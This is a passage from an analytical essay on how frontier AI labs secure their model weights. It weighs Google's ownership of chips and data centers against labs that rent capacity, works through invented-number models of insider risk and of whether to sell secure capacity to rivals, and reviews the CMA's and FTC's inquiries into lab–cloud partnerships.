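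The compromise works only until the lab releases the model. Suppose a lab trains a model for three months and tests it for one, all at a single site, then serves it from ten sites for eight months before a better model replaces it. The weights are in one place for a third of that year. They may be most valuable to a spy during those four months, because the model is then ahead of anything on sale. But they are still worth stealing after release, when they can be stolen from any of the ten sites. A stricter lab could keep serving its largest model from two sites and offer a smaller one everywhere else, though queues would be longer and some customers would be annoyed.

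Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI therefore might not have had the final say over where copies went, even if it chose only a few sites.

Size is also a problem because the SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to one facility. Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites will total about 1.4 gigawatts, but individually they range from 168 to 430 megawatts. A training run that needed 600 megawatts would fit in Abilene but not in any of these sites, so under the draft Anthropic would have to shrink the run or find a bigger site. Relatively few companies have a site that large, so Anthropic would have far fewer suppliers to choose from for such runs than its long list suggests.

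## Whether owning chips and data centers gives a lasting security advantage

Google can train Gemini, its family of frontier models, in its own data centers on TPUs it designed, so it doesn't have to rent a site big enough for its next training run. If owning the infrastructure makes a developer's weights safer, Google should be the clearest example.

### What an owner can do that a tenant can't

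An owner can adopt a security measure without negotiating with another company. If Google's security team wanted a hall with shielded racks and interlocking doors, it would have to persuade Google's managers, while Anthropic would have to persuade a chain of landlords and lenders. The owner could save a few months on each decision, and that time could add up.

An owner also has all the records. Google's investigators can compare door logs with login records the same day, while a tenant's can see only the logs they are entitled to under the contract.

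If Google finds a weakness in how TPUs protect their memory, it can also fix it in the next generation of the chip. A lab that buys from NVIDIA gets the defences that NVIDIA expects its customers in general to pay for. Google's attestation is a weak guarantee for a tenant, because Google is vouching for its own systems. This hardly matters when Google is protecting its own weights, since it has to trust itself anyway.

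Even Google depends partly on other companies. It doesn't own a chip factory, and its private AI service relies on AMD's memory encryption. Owning chips and data centers also doesn't reduce the number of people who have to be near the machines, because someone still has to guard the doors and replace failed parts. But these people work for the company that would suffer from a theft, so it is clear who is responsible for vetting them.

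A large company can also spread the cost of security over its other businesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspecting hardware, training guards and tracking hostile intelligence services costs $600 million a year for a company of any size, and that a hardened training site costs another $2 billion. If AI training accounts for a sixth of a large company's use of the shared work, security for AI training costs that company $2.1 billion. A lab working alone would pay $2.6 billion, about 24% more. The gap is limited because the most expensive part, the isolated site, has little use beyond protecting weights.

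A lab that rents from Google can also benefit from shared security costs, since Google's guards protect the machines it rents too. Lower costs are therefore a good reason to use a large host, but a weaker reason to own one.

### What a bigger company has to defend

A large company has more people for a spy to recruit. Suppose a foreign service has a 0.01% chance each year of recruiting any given person with access to the weights. If *n* people have access and the chances are independent, the chance that it recruits at least one is

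1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

With 100 people this is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 26%. The figure depends on how many people can access the weights, not how many work for the company. Google could in principle keep that group as small as any lab's, but many more teams would have a reason to ask for access.

Those teams exist because Google puts its models into so many products. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) noted in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google was using or planning to use such models in services including search, and selling them through its cloud. Most products only send questions to a model and receive answers, so their engineers don't need the weights. But each product adds servers, accounts and code that Google has to keep separate from the machines that hold the weights.

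Google also rents machines to the public. A spy could open a cloud account under a false name and try to break out of the rented machine into the rest of the network. Google has defended against this for years and is probably good at it, but a lab that leases an entire site doesn't face this risk at that site.

Selling TPUs creates another risk. Some will soon be in buildings that Fluidstack runs for Anthropic, and an intelligence service that got hold of one could take it apart and search for flaws that also exist in the TPUs Google uses itself. NVIDIA has the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's Jalapeño will be harder to obtain because OpenAI isn't selling it, although it will still be in other companies' data centers.

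A company that owns its data centers may also face less scrutiny. When a lab rents data center space, the two companies must put their responsibilities in writing, and the lab has a reason to check that the owner meets them. Inside Google, the people who want a model released and the people who want more protection report to the same executives. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, could halt a deployment independently of the company's leadership. The Institute recommended an independent audit. Good internal auditors could do much of the checking that a tenant would do, but outsiders would have to trust their findings.

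Ownership also does little for know-how, as the theft of Google's chip designs by one of its own engineers shows.

### What outsiders have measured

No public study has applied the same tests to Google's defences and those of the independent labs. The available comparisons cover what companies publish or plan.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government from 2023 onward. Three yes-or-no criteria covered model weights: whether the company documented its cybersecurity for weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two criteria, and eleven companies met none. The average score was 16.7%, which implies that the other two companies, Google and Amazon, met one each.

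Google's lower score doesn't show that its weights were easier to steal, because the researchers used only what companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They acknowledged that a company might keep quiet for security reasons. Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to mention an insider-risk programme as part of its security standard, but a company of Google's size very likely had one too.

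AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, ranked the companies differently. One category scored how well they were preparing to protect weights and code from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, which is close to RAND's SL5. In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3%, and OpenAI and Microsoft 0%. Google's two-point lead means little because the scores are, as Stein-Perlman says, largely judgment calls. The low scores are more informative, since 5% would be surprising if owning chips and buildings had already taken Google most of the way to SL5. However, he too could judge only what was public.

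| Comparison | What it scored | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to the end of 2024 | Public evidence of weight security | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Preparation for the most capable attackers | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety in general | C | C+ | C |

A panel of seven experts assigns the Institute's grades using 37 indicators, which cover topics such as whistleblowing and watermarks. No indicator is devoted to protecting model weights, so Anthropic's higher grade is almost no evidence of whose weights are harder to steal.

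In an older scoring of company safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58% overall and Anthropic 82%, but singled out Amazon's account of its data centers' physical security as particularly strong. A lab that rents its data centers has much less physical security of its own to describe than a company that owns them.

Another clue is the security targets in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company means to handle severe risks from its models. The April 2026 version raised the security standard for models that people might misuse to "Security Level 2+", according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. AI Lab Watch found that, in an earlier version, Google recommended roughly SL4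 only for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. It also complained that Google gave no details and called the levels recommendations.

Anthropic, which rents nearly all of its chips and data centers, says it has put in place protections close to SL3. If ownership made high security much cheaper for Google, one might expect Google to promise more security than the companies that rent from it, but so far it hasn't. Google may well exceed its published targets, though, and a cautious company has good reason to promise less than it delivers.

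### From an advantage to a barrier

Even if Google is more secure, its rivals may still be able to compete. They might buy equivalent protection or build it themselves, and customers might not care enough about the difference to switch.

Customers would have trouble telling which lab was more secure. AI Lab Watch's article points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level. A bank choosing between Gemini and Claude can compare how well they write code, but it can't test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. The bank may not care much about such a theft either, since the thief would get the model and not necessarily the bank's data.

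The same article argues that SL5 would slow development so much that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive, except perhaps as a supplier to the US government. If so, a company that owns its chips and data centers might be able to reach SL5 sooner than its rivals but choose not to, leaving that advantage unused.

A legal requirement would change this. Suppose a government allowed only developers with SL5 to train models above a certain capability, and Google could comply in two years while independent labs needed five. Google could then train these models three years before the labs could. The labs' disadvantage would come from the law's timing as much as from Google's data centers, so announcing the requirement early would reduce it.

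Independent labs are becoming a little more like Google. OpenAI has designed a chip and is developing its own site, Project Camellia, and Anthropic has enough cash to do the same. Rivals can copy Google's advantage, so it isn't permanent. But copying it will be slow, because Project Camellia's electricity arrives between 2028 and 2032. A lead of several years could matter a great deal if, during that time, the models become worth a state's greatest effort to steal.

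A lab could close the gap most quickly by renting secure capacity from an integrated company, if the company is willing to sell it.

### When it pays to sell to a rival

An integrated company earns a margin, *m*, when it sells secure capacity to a rival lab. If it owns a share, *s*, of the rival, it also gains that share of the extra profit, *p*, that the rival makes by using the capacity. But its own models lose some profit, *L*, because the rival has become stronger. The company gains from the sale if

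*m* + *s* × *p* > *L*.

In an invented example, *m* is $3 billion, *p* is $10 billion and *L* is $4 billion. A company that owns 14% of the rival gains 3 + 0.14 × 10 = $4.4 billion by selling, which is more than *L*, so it sells. With no stake, it would gain only $3 billion and would refuse. The company sells if its stake is above (4 − 3) / 10, or 10%.

Refusing to sell would be foreclosure, and it protects the company's own models only if the rival can't find equally secure hosting elsewhere. Suppose the rival has a 75% chance of finding it. Refusing would then save the company only a quarter of the $4 billion on average, so *L* falls to 1. The company sells even without a stake, because 3 is more than 1. With these numbers, a company with no stake sells whenever the rival's chance of finding another such host is above 25%.

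The margin also depends on demand from other customers. If another customer would pay almost as much for the machines, selling to the rival might earn only $0.5 billion more. Even a company with a 14% stake would then refuse to sell to the rival when no other host is secure enough, because $0.5 billion plus $1.4 billion is less than $4 billion.

| Situation (invented numbers, $ billion) | *m* | *s* × *p* | *L* | Decision |
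|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% stake, no other secure host | 3 | 1.4 | 4 | Sell |
| No stake, no other secure host | 3 | 0 | 4 | Refuse |
| No stake, 75% chance of another secure host | 3 | 0 | 1 | Sell |
| 14% stake, no other secure host, another customer waiting | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 | Refuse |

A company is most tempted to withhold its security from rivals when that security is much better than anyone else's, which is also when rivals most need to buy it. If several hosts offer similar protection, each has little to gain by withholding it.

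### Google's sales to Anthropic and OpenAI

The first row of the table resembles Google's position with Anthropic. In mid-2026, Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic, a stake then valued at about $135 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Google's stake gains about $140 million for every $1 billion increase in Anthropic's value. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, although Claude competes directly with Gemini.

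However, the stake may not be why Google sells. Google also rents capacity to OpenAI, in which it has no publicly known stake, so *s* in the formula is zero for that deal. Google more likely sells because OpenAI and Anthropic could buy from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or a neocloud if it turned them away. Even SpaceX rented Anthropic a data center, though SpaceX's own lab competes with Anthropic.

These deals show that Google will sell rivals ordinary computing, but not that it would sell them state-grade security, which nobody is known to have yet. If Google developed a much better version of its hardened TPU platform, it could keep that version to itself for a year or two while still selling plenty of ordinary TPUs. Anthropic would then have the chips it wanted, but only Google's older protection.

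Google's reasons could also change. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Google could sell some of them. In the example, a company whose stake fell from 14% to 8% would gain 3.8 from the next sale and would refuse it if the rival had nowhere else to go. Google would still have to honor its existing contract, but a contract signed in 2026 doesn't require it to offer protections it invents in 2030.

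A host that is obliged to serve a tenant can still protect it poorly. Suppose Google could save $100 million a year by guarding a tenant's hall less carefully, and this raised the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost Anthropic's shareholders $100 billion, the added expected loss would be $1 billion a year. A 14% owner would bear $140 million of that, more than it would save. An owner with less than 10% would gain overall, unless it also counted the damage to its reputation as a host, which could be large. Google's stake therefore gives Anthropic some protection against neglect by Google, which OpenAI lacks.

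### Microsoft and Amazon, which build models too

Microsoft and Amazon supply the labs but, like Google, also build their own models. Both could become more reluctant to help the labs as those models improve.

At its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft presented seven of its own models under the name MAI, HotHardware reported. They include MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which Microsoft trained from scratch without using outputs from OpenAI's or anyone else's models. Others generate images, transcribe speech and write code, and one of the coding models is already rolling out to users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant.

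Microsoft also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. With the same invented values, it would gain 3 + 2.7 = $5.7 billion by selling secure capacity to OpenAI, so it would refuse only if it stood to lose more than that on its own models. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion. Until the payments reach that limit, Microsoft earns money from each OpenAI sale in addition to any gain in the value of its shares. Afterwards it would have less reason to help OpenAI grow, at about the time its own models might be good enough to compete.

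Microsoft's position with Anthropic is different. It promised to invest up to $5 billion, which would buy about 1.3% of the company at the $380 billion valuation of February 2026. In the example, that stake adds only $0.13 billion, so Microsoft should refuse to supply Anthropic. In fact it signed a large supply contract. Either its margin is high or it expects its own models to lose little, perhaps because Anthropic could have used other suppliers. Microsoft announced that deal in November 2025, before it presented the MAI models, so its next contract with Anthropic will be a better test.

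Amazon had its own Titan models by 2023, but it also earns money when customers choose Claude on Bedrock. Nolan reports estimates that put its stake in Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens, above the 12% limit in Anthropic's later prospectus. At 12%, Amazon would gain 4.2 in the example, barely enough for it to sell. It probably loses less than Google when Claude wins a customer, because it sells many other companies' models and has a smaller chatbot business to protect. Amazon therefore looks like the safest of the three to depend on for secure capacity, at least while its ambitions for its own models stay modest.

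### What the competition authorities looked at

A competition authority could, in principle, stop an integrated company from using its security to keep rivals out. Authorities in the United States and Britain have examined partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies, but on the public record they were looking at other issues.

In January 2025 the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the staff report on the partnerships, according to Weber and Levesque in *Cloud and Competition Policy*. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from its section on how the partnerships might affect competition.

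Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation. The staff had studied only three partnerships in less than a year, and he advised readers to skip the section or treat it with great scepticism. Still, he thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the big technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to prevent them from suppressing that challenge by controlling AI developers. He also feared that hasty regulation would drive the technology to hostile countries. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed that the three cloud companies played a significant part in shaping AI markets, but she mainly wanted future study to examine whether agreements between such companies might restrict free speech. Neither statement mentions protecting models from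 theft.

The CMA had to answer a narrower question, whether each AI partnership counted as a merger it could review. A deal qualifies only if one company gains enough influence over another and the business in the UK is large enough. The lowest level of influence that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy. None of the CMA's five inquiries into AI partnerships led to an in-depth investigation.

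| Partnership | CMA's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, 2024 | Outside its merger powers | The agreements didn't make Mistral dependent on Microsoft |
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | A merger, but cleared | Inflection had a limited presence in the UK |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Outside its merger powers | Amazon might have influence, but Anthropic's UK business was too small |
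| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Outside its merger powers | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Outside its merger powers | Microsoft had a high level of influence, but not control |

Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* explains the Mistral and Inflection decisions, and Data Phoenix's *The CMA's investigation into the Google-Anthropic partnership is officially in Phase 1* explains the Amazon decision.

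In the Google case, the CMA found that Google's shares carried no votes and gave it no seat on Anthropic's board. Google had a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters. The CMA also gave weight to how Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on any one company. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic sold its models through several channels.

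The OpenAI case took much longer. The CMA opened it in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later, possibly with Microsoft's help. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft accepted it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA decided that this influence had not grown into control, partly because a change in January 2025 let OpenAI get more of its computing elsewhere.

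The CMA's main foreclosure concern in that case was that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from Microsoft's competitors in cloud computing and office software. The concern here is that a cloud company might keep secure capacity from a lab. The CMA also stressed that its decision not to treat the partnership as a merger didn't mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

Neither the CMA's decision on Google and Anthropic nor the summary of its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI discusses the security of model weights, though both documents have many passages redacted for confidentiality. The omission was reasonable at the time, because no lab was claiming to withstand attacks by states, so none needed a host that could.

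The CMA's approach could nevertheless account for security. In the Mistral case, it explained that a computing contract can give the supplier material influence over a developer that comes to depend on it. Anthropic passed that test because it had more than one supplier. But if a lab needed SL5 for its best model and only Google could provide it, contracts with ten other clouds would not show that the lab was independent. An authority would have to count only the hosts that could guard the weights and had room for them, and nobody has yet published such a count.
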